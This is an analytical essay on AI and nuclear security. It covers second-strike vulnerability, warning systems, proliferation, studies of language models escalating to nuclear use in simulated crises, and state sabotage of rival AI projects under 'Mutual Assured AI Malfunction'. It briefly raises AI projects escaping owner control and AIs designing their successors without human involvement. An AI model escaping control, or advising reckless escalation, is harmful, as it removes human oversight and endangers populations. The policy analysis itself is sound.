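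People also make fatal mistakes by disregarding correct data. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile crew killed two British airmen after its system misidentified their jet as a missile. Ordering crews to trust their systems less would therefore guard against errors like the Patriot crew's but make errors like the *Vincennes* crew's more likely.

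Defenders of AI advice can reply that better intelligence prevents mistaken wars. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rivals often fight because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Russia's leaders seem to have expected Ukraine to collapse quickly in 2022, and an accurate forecast might have changed their minds if their advisers had shown it to them and they had believed it. Better intelligence can also encourage an attack by revealing that a rival is weaker than it seemed.

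Another problem with warnings of attack is that most crises do not end in one, so even a fairly accurate system can give mostly false alarms. A system might detect 90 percent of real attacks in advance and give a false alarm in 5 percent of the other crises. If one crisis in 100 leads to an attack, then 1,000 crises would produce nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so about 15 percent of the warnings would be right. Such a system could still be worth having if a government responded to warnings by checking other sources and moving aircraft into shelters, but it would be disastrous if the government responded with a pre-emptive attack.

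## AI and the security of nuclear deterrents

A nuclear deterrent works only if enough of it would survive an attack to strike back. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that AI's effect on this second-strike capability matters more for global security than AI's economic or conventional military benefits. Even a state with far better AI cannot dominate rivals that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

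To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to do three hard things at almost the same time: stop the victim from launching its missiles on warning, sink its submarines and destroy its mobile launchers (Pimpale, 2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*). If the attacker fails at even one of these, the victim may still be able to destroy the attacker's cities in retaliation.

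### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a deterrent to find, because they are quiet and radio waves barely penetrate seawater. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on their submarines staying hidden. AI can already help pick faint signals out of noise and combine readings from different sensors. Horowitz cites Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that built large sets of ocean data and tried to train software to track submarines better than people can.

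Continuous tracking of every submarine at sea is still hypothetical. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones could do it soon, because they are small, have little power and struggle to communicate. Sensors in a narrow passage, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect a submarine going through, but the attacker would then have to follow it into the open ocean, perhaps for weeks. Even watching the passages would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, as well as AI, would have to improve first.

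OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) makes the boldest case for worrying that submarines will become easier to detect. In its scenario, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old pace. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's life.

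This scenario is hypothetical, and the paper avoids predicting dates. But it shows how poorly military planning would cope with such a pace, since a navy that waits for proof that its submarines are detectable will need decades to replace them. Pruet and colleagues support the scenario with research on magnetic detectors, which sense the disturbance that a metal hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The most sensitive detectors use superconductors, which need extreme cold. If AI helped to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, navies could deploy these detectors much more widely. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough.

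Faster science would not translate directly into longer detection ranges. A hull's magnetic disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive would reach only about 2.2 times as far. Someone would also have to build, place and power the sensors, and the same research might produce quieter submarines. OpenAI benefits commercially if people believe AI will transform science, though the paper also quotes sceptics such as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by helping researchers get good predictions out of wrong theories.

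### Finding mobile missiles

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles, so satellites and drones can see them when nothing blocks the view. Militaries already use AI to sort the images and combine them with other intelligence. But no military has publicly shown that it can track all of a major power's launchers at once and destroy them before they move.

Horowitz stresses the delay between seeing a launcher and hitting it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, in which time a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can drive 20 kilometres. The attacker would therefore have to keep watching each launcher and redirect its weapons in flight, or have weapons waiting close by. It would have to do this across a large hostile country whose forces were trying to hide.

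Mobile launchers would be easier to find in a surprise attack. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that they stay in their garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker knows to look. The defender could keep more of them moving in peacetime, but this wears out crews and vehicles.

Tunnels and decoys are other countermeasures, and Pimpale thinks states could adopt them fairly quickly. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and adds 300 decoys that look the same from above. An attacker with 200 weapons would destroy 50 real launchers on average, even if every weapon hit its target. AI might learn to recognise the decoys, for instance by noticing that no crews or supply trucks visit them, but the owner could then send trucks to the decoys too. This contest has no obvious winner, though a decoy usually costs much less than the weapon that destroys it.

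### How many weapons survive

Detection has to be nearly perfect before a disarming strike looks safe. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers in the field, each with one warhead, and two submarines at sea, and the attacker destroys 90 percent of whatever it finds.

| Share of targets found | Launchers that survive | Chance that at least one submarine survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 80% |
| 80% | 28 | 48% |
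| 90% | 19 | 34% |
| 99% | 11 | 21% |

Even if an attacker detects 99 percent of the launchers, 11 survive. If missile defences have an even chance of stopping each warhead, five or six get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 11 is about 1 in 2,000. A leader would need an extraordinary reason to accept the likely loss of several cities.

These figures assume that each success or failure is independent of the others, and they could mislead if that is wrong. A sensor that unexpectedly works against one submarine will probably work against both. If an attack blocked the order to retaliate, the number of surviving weapons would not matter.

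Some strategists also deny that a few surviving weapons are enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that a minimal retaliatory force "fails to perform the broader functions required for credible deterrence". A state with only such a force has fewer ways to answer a limited nuclear attack and fewer weapons in reserve if it faces two crises at once. This objection is reasonable when the aim is to protect allies or deter small attacks, but it is weaker against the fear that AI will make an all-out first strike attractive, because 11 warheads could destroy 11 cities.

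A state may fear for its nuclear weapons before any rival is confident that it can destroy them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that a rival can find nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. A government that expects to lose 89 of its 100 launchers has a reason to put them on higher alert, even if the remaining 11 would be enough to deter its enemy. Exaggerated claims about AI surveillance could therefore do some of the same damage as real surveillance.

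### Command systems and missile defence

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors that warn of an attack, the links leaders use to confer, and the channels that carry their orders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could disable these systems very quickly. NTI (2025), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, adds that attackers could use AI and large datasets to target the people responsible for nuclear security.

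AI agents have broken into government networks, and companies have published detailed evidence of it. There is no well-documented public case of them reaching a nuclear command system, which should be much harder to enter than a foreign ministry's mail server. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that modernising American nuclear command, control and communications will require better governance and more resilience as well as technical upgrades.

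A state could also damage a rival's nuclear deterrent by accident. Some militaries use the same command systems for nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle could cut the rival's nuclear communications. The rival would then have to decide whether this was deliberate. Horowitz also fears that faster conventional war will lead governments to adopt launch on warning (firing before incoming weapons land) or to give commanders advance authority to launch. But he notes that nuclear states already plan for sudden conventional defeat.

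States may put AI into their own warning systems too. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that this could increase the risks of both false alarms and missed attacks. One difficulty is that developers have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from. But if it worked, software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to check the warning, and NTI counts greater confidence in warnings among AI's possible benefits.

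Missile defence matters mainly after a first strike, when it has fewer warheads to stop. AI might help defences distinguish warheads from decoys, though this is a projection. Although the United States has been deploying more defences, *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts still do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon.

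Russia has looked for ways around these defences anyway. Burevestnik is meant to stay in the air for a very long time and approach from unexpected directions. It could stabilise deterrence by making retaliation more certain. But if Russia launched it early in a crisis to keep it safe, the United States might think an attack had begun.

### Why insecure states may automate more

Experts disagree about whether AI will increase nuclear risk, and both sides make sensible arguments. Horowitz thinks each side could be right at different times, because what people believe about a technology often differs from what it can do.

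People tend to expect too much of a new technology at first. The main danger in this period is automation bias, and a military might trust a warning system trained on too little data. Disappointments and accidents then lower expectations while the technology keeps improving, which creates what Horowitz calls a trust gap. In the American Civil War, Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading ones were available, which probably made their army less effective. A nuclear command with a trust gap might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. With enough experience, people's expectations match the technology's performance, and both kinds of mistake become less likely.

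A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack may accept a higher chance of an accident to let software speed up its nuclear decisions, while a state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from that speed. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. Autocrats may also prefer software because an officer might refuse an order to launch.

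Russia's Poseidon torpedo and the American B-21 bomber fit this pattern. Poseidon, which Russia has been developing, is an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast, though outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. The United States decided to keep a crew on the B-21, its new bomber. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

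Two examples chosen to illustrate the theory are weak evidence for it, and other explanations are possible. North Korea may want automation but lack the satellites and data to make it work. A dictator who fears disloyal officers may also fear software that could be hacked. The theory predicts that states should lose interest in risky automation as their forces become safer, which researchers could eventually check.

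### The 1983 false alarm and Perimeter

Horowitz draws on two Soviet cases, neither of which involved modern AI. On September 26, 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a satellite warning system called Oko to give a false alert of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

Petrov later explained that a real attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the system because it was new. The incident illustrates a point Horowitz makes in passing, that a small trust gap can be useful because people who doubt even a good warning system will check it. Horowitz also thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had believed the warning. That is harder to establish, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, and Soviet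 ground radars would have shown no missiles.

The other case is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, the system looked for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to strike.

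Perimeter supports Horowitz's theory, but it also suggests refining it to distinguish a state's confidence in its weapons from its confidence in its command. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, and many would probably have survived an attack, but its leaders were less sure that they would survive to order retaliation. Better submarines would do little to reassure a state with that worry.

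It is also unclear whether Perimeter made war more likely. A leader who knows retaliation is certain can wait when a warning looks doubtful, as one would want in a case like Petrov's. But if the system had registered an accident as an attack and lost contact with Moscow, it might have given launch authority to officers who had no idea what was happening.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

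If leaders start asking language models for advice in a crisis, the models' tendencies will matter even if a person makes every decision. Two studies from 2026 tested those tendencies and seem at first to disagree.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident was told it was one.

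Payne reports that 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes short of all-out war. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's moves into all-out nuclear war, and Gemini chose it once. Claude never reached that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time in response to nuclear threats and strikes.

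GPT-5.2 escalated far more in games with a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a known final turn, it won six out of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change, but testing only without time pressure would have given a misleading picture of this model.

The rules probably explain much of the violence. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The 95 percent figure seems to include every game that passed a certain level of escalation. Some options above that level were only threats, so the share of games in which a model used a nuclear weapon may be lower.

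*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked eight models every question five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

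In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

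Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, each with about 16 turns and two players, while the under 2 percent found by Jensen and colleagues is a share of single answers. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, the chance of at least one use in 31 independent decisions would be about 47 percent. Repetition could therefore explain a good part of the gap, and the rules of Payne's games could explain much of the rest.

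The best-supported finding is that the models are inconsistent. In Jensen's study, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once could not tell that a second try might give the opposite advice. This finding comes from comparing each model's answers across runs, so it does not depend on knowing which answers are correct.

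Neither study can show whether AI advice would make nuclear war more likely. They had no human players or experts for comparison, and a real leader would hear from other advisers and could ask for more information. An earlier wargame about the United States and China, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but it had no nuclear options. Developers have also released newer models since these tests. The studies are most useful as a warning that any government planning to use a model this way should test that exact system many times, with and without a deadline.

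### Hiding a new nuclear programme

AI might also increase the number of nuclear states. New nuclear states would start with small arsenals that are easy to destroy, and Horowitz expects states with such arsenals to be the most tempted by automation.

The main obstacle to building a bomb in secret has been producing enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually takes large facilities that inspectors and satellites can find. Designing and assembling the weapon leaves fewer traces. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI could replace some of the scarce experts a weapons programme needs and, together with new manufacturing methods, make the programme smaller and harder to detect. AI can also help inspectors by searching satellite images and trade records.

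Their model treats this as a race between two scores. P measures the ability to conceal a programme, and D the ability to detect one. The Relative Advantage Index is P minus D. It starts at 20 − 50 = −30, which gives detectors a comfortable lead. The chance of detecting an attempt depends on this gap:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

Detection is almost certain when the difference in scores is −30. The chance of detection is 55 percent when the scores are equal and 12 percent when the difference is +10. It never falls below 10 percent, because a defector or a lucky photograph can always expose a programme.

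The model assumes a 5 percent chance each year that some state starts a secret programme. Once concealment is about 40 points ahead of detection, more states are tempted, and the rate can rise to four times that level. P grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, at a speed that depends on AI. D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

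| Scenario | Initial doubling time of concealment | Ordinary detection upgrades | Early, large detection upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. The starting scores are their own judgement, and the 76 percent figure falls to 33 percent without the assumption that more states will try. In the model, detectors also have only one chance to discover each attempt, whereas a real programme lasts for years. With a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, detectors would find about 41 percent of programmes that lasted five years.

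Another objection, suggested by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, is that states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because so many people already use it at work. That may be true of design work, but familiarity with AI helps less with running a large plant in secret.

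The comparison between scenarios is more useful than any single percentage. Early investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk if AI progress is slow, but helps much less if concealment improves as fast as in the last scenario. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then lower the risk more by controlling the enabling technologies, or by giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb, than by buying better detectors.

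## Sabotaging a rival's AI programme

If a state expects a rival's AI to eventually threaten its nuclear deterrent, it could wait and strengthen the deterrent, or launch a preventive attack to stop the AI project.

### Why the rival's promises would not help

An attack harms both sides, so they should in principle prefer a bargain. In 1995 James Fearon explained why two states may fail to reach one even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. A state about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to behave well afterwards, because nobody will be able to hold it to that promise. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

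Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year for ten years. A war costs each of them 100, and the winner takes all the remaining income. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 400 from fighting now. Both would do better by agreeing to split the income 45–55 in favour of the rising state, which would give them 450 and 550. But after a year the rising state will have a 90 percent chance of winning. It could then expect 710 from a war over the remaining nine years' income and only 495 from keeping the agreement. To avoid that war, the declining state would have to leave it at least 710 of the remaining 900. Even if the declining state received the whole first year's income, it could expect at most 290 in total, so it does better to fight now.

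Promises about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be similarly hard to believe. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues, for example, that an American promise to use such a system only peacefully would not reassure Russia.

Experts disagree about whether AI could shift power that far. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). During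 a tenfold speed-up, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reply that there may be no sudden jump, that China could probably steal the leading model, and that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents well enough to stay safe without leading in AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and many discoveries to take years to become weapons or products. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) treats the idea that superintelligence could create an opportunity for a disarming strike as an example of the hype about military AI.

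A commitment problem does not make an attack inevitable either. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### Denying chips

The mildest way to slow a rival's AI project is to stop selling it the equipment it needs. Frontier models need specialised chips, and few firms can make the best ones. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. It has since tightened and loosened the rules several times, and CNAS (2026) notes that Americans still debate whether to restrict sales at all.

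A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and usually has to train smaller models. It can also run fewer copies of its models, which matters if the danger is a huge workforce of automated researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its benchmark scores.

Developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips with better methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, as Jason Ross Arnold recounts in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Smuggling and China's own chip industry also weaken the controls.

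Denying a rival chips can provoke an attack, even though it destroys nothing. In 1941 an American oil embargo helped persuade Japan's leaders to go to war before their reserves ran out. A state that cannot buy chips may likewise conclude that its position will only get worse. It also has less to lose if both sides start attacking data centres, because it has fewer of them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

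### From spying to air strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the more hostile options from least to most destructive. Spying comes first, because an attacker has to learn what the rival project is trying to build and which people and facilities it depends on. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. The claim is sweeping, but even partial access would help with later sabotage.

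The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders could make a model train badly or its hardware fail more often. The developer might blame ordinary faults. The results of large training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect but also makes it hard for the attacker to know whether it worked. A developer that notices a problem can also go back to an earlier saved version and lose only some time.

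An attacker that needs a faster or more certain effect might launch an overt cyberattack on a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply. It could then escalate to missile or air strikes, and after that to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found relatively cheap attacks could disable the top AI data centres for months.

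There is no well-documented public case of a state covertly spoiling a rival's training run, though successful sabotage might never come to light. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* accuses China of sabotage as well as theft. The institute is a partisan organisation that favours a harder line on China, and much of its case concerns theft and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Both help China catch up but do not stop American AI development.

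The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

States have already attacked data centres openly. Before dawn on March 1, 2026, the second day of the war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking and payments. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

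A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, but RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes this to debris from a nearby strike. Georgia Tech describes the attacks in the Emirates as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Balents (2026) reports in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards later published a list of dozens of further targets belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

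The strikes confirm that drones can put large data centres out of action. They are poor evidence about preventive attacks on AI projects, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun and the sites mostly served businesses. The US military ran an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The strikes also cannot show how likely a peacetime attack on a data centre would be to start a war.

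### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed the best-known theory of AI sabotage with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under their theory, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

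The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which states deter nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to act first by sabotaging a rival's AI project, because it could endanger them whether it succeeds or escapes its owner's control.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because rivals have a strong motive to stop a dangerous project and can spy on it and damage it, while its owner cannot reliably protect it. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and a rival could attack it during construction.

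They do not expect this balance to look after itself, so they propose several measures to steady it:

- Governments should tell each other which steps they would take, and in what order, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.
- Better cyberattacks would make bombing less necessary.
- Companies should build large AI data centres far from cities.
- States should learn to distinguish projects that seek dominance from ordinary AI services, if possible through inspections.
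- No state should fortify its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.
- Rogue states and extremist groups must not acquire large numbers of AI chips, since deterrence works only on rational opponents.

The comparison with the 1972 treaty has a weakness. The treaty left both countries' cities exposed, but each side protected its retaliatory forces, which made a first strike pointless. Under MAIM, states would leave exposed what a rival wants to destroy. Mazarr likewise objects that MAIM turns the threat to strike first into a policy.

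Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM need not meet the standards of nuclear deterrence, because it does not depend on retaliation and only has to hold for some years, until states can build a more verifiable system. That is a fair answer, but it also means the long nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would work.

The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that in 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with member states willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by air strike. Such strikes would enforce an international agreement, which the simplest form of MAIM does not require.

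### When sabotage would pay

A simple rule shows what a government would have to believe before it chose sabotage. Sabotage pays if

s × q × L > C + e × W

where s is the chance that the sabotage works, q the chance that the project would otherwise give the rival dominance, and L the loss from that dominance. On the other side, C is the direct cost of the sabotage, e the chance that it starts a war, and W the cost of the war. In the first row of the table, s = 0.5, q = 0.2, L = 100, C = 1, e = 0.05 and W = 100. The other rows change only the values shown, and all the numbers are illustrative.

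| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Sabotage half as likely to work (s = 0.25) | 5 | 6 | No |
| Air strike, more effective but riskier (s = 0.8, e = 0.3) | 16 | 31 | No |
| The same air strike, with dominance twice as likely (q = 0.4) | 32 | 31 | Barely |

With the starting values, sabotage is no longer worthwhile once the chance of war reaches 9 percent. The last two rows are more worrying because they differ only in the estimate of the rival's prospects. An intelligence agency that in good faith put q at 0.4 instead of 0.2 could make an air strike seem sensible rather than terrible.

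Such estimates could easily differ by that much. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. An official who believed this would set q very low. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it is "quite possible" that China privately has very good models. An official who took this seriously would set q higher.

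The rule also assumes that successful sabotage removes the danger for good, but sabotage may only delay it. If the rival has a 60 percent chance of rebuilding and winning anyway, the starting gain falls from 10 to 4, and sabotage is no longer worthwhile. An attack can also strengthen the rival's determination. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in 2011 that Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor pushed Iraq into a secret and much more serious effort to build a bomb. A delay is worth more if the attacker can use it to catch up or negotiate.

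The rule also omits the possibility that the victim might sabotage the attacker's own AI project in return. It ignores how the quantities affect each other: a rival that believes it is close to dominance will fight harder to protect its project, so e may rise along with q. And it compares sabotage only with doing nothing, although a government could also wait for better intelligence or offer a deal.

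Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. A state that expects a 90 percent chance of sabotage might therefore continue for the sake of the other 10 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer the state towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is plausible, but it is a more modest aim than preventing a bid for dominance.

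### Seeing a rival's progress

Arnold considers poor visibility the most substantial problem with MAIM. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but those counts don't show whether researchers have found a better algorithm. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a breakthrough, because dozens of teams work at different sites and progress could come in bursts too short for an intelligence agency to follow. Spies who monitor a project's progress can also steal from it, so the victim can't tell which they are there to do.

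Arnold worries that this uncertainty could set off the kind of spiral Schelling described. But the pressure to strike first should be weaker than with nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre leaves the rival's missiles and most of its hackers untouched, so it offers little protection unless the rival's ability to strike back depends on the AI in that data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They are right that governments would make bad guesses anyway. But a government that has publicly threatened to act on its guesses will find it harder to wait for better evidence.

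### Where to draw the line

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but an AI developer can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". For example, China might object to American superintelligence without being able to say which training run went too far.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the red line, and see clear grounds for sabotage if a huge fleet of AIs is designing its successors without human involvement. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

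The power grid is a weaker comparison than it seems, because attackers know when they are trying to cause a blackout, even if they cannot predict the response. A laboratory's managers may never think they have crossed a line as AI's share of its research rises from 60 percent to 80 and then 95, and outsiders would find it even harder to tell.

### Dispersed projects

A developer could also spread its work across many sites or hide some of them. According to Mazarr's later summary, Rehman and colleagues doubted that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even destroying the buildings might leave the trained model intact, since its owner can keep copies elsewhere.

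Spreading a project across several sites protects it better against destruction than against delay. Suppose a project runs at ten equal sites, and an attacker has an independent 80 percent chance of disabling each one. The attacker has only about an 11 percent chance of disabling all ten, but on average would remove 80 percent of the project's computing power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, describes facilities that companies can build now with proven technology and that could protect models from the most capable state hackers. These facilities are meant for running finished models, not training new ones, and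 they guard against theft and tampering but not missiles.

### Whether an attack would escalate

In 2018 the Trump administration indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that China would dare to sabotage a major American project. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If American officials expected this, they would treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff.

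Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as more officials understand the danger. They also think a state could start with milder steps, which would warn the developer before anyone considered a missile strike.

The self-defence argument may persuade the attacker's allies, but the victim's reaction matters more for escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments still regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an attack. Graduated steps could help if the victim recognises them as warnings. Covert sabotage is a poor warning because the developer may never realise it was meant as one.

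Rehman and colleagues feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also saw that a developer could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacked and using it to block any attack. This gives the developer a reason to work faster and hide more of its work. Rivals then find it harder to judge the developer's progress and are tempted to act earlier.

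### Preparing to strike or to withstand a strike

Planning for sabotage is entering the American policy debate. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urges the US government to study whether diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks or military strikes could keep China from reaching AGI first. He also wants agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

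Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, nonetheless emphasises them. His proposal is not government policy, but Chinese officials may not be sure of that, and some may see it as a reason to hide or protect their own projects.

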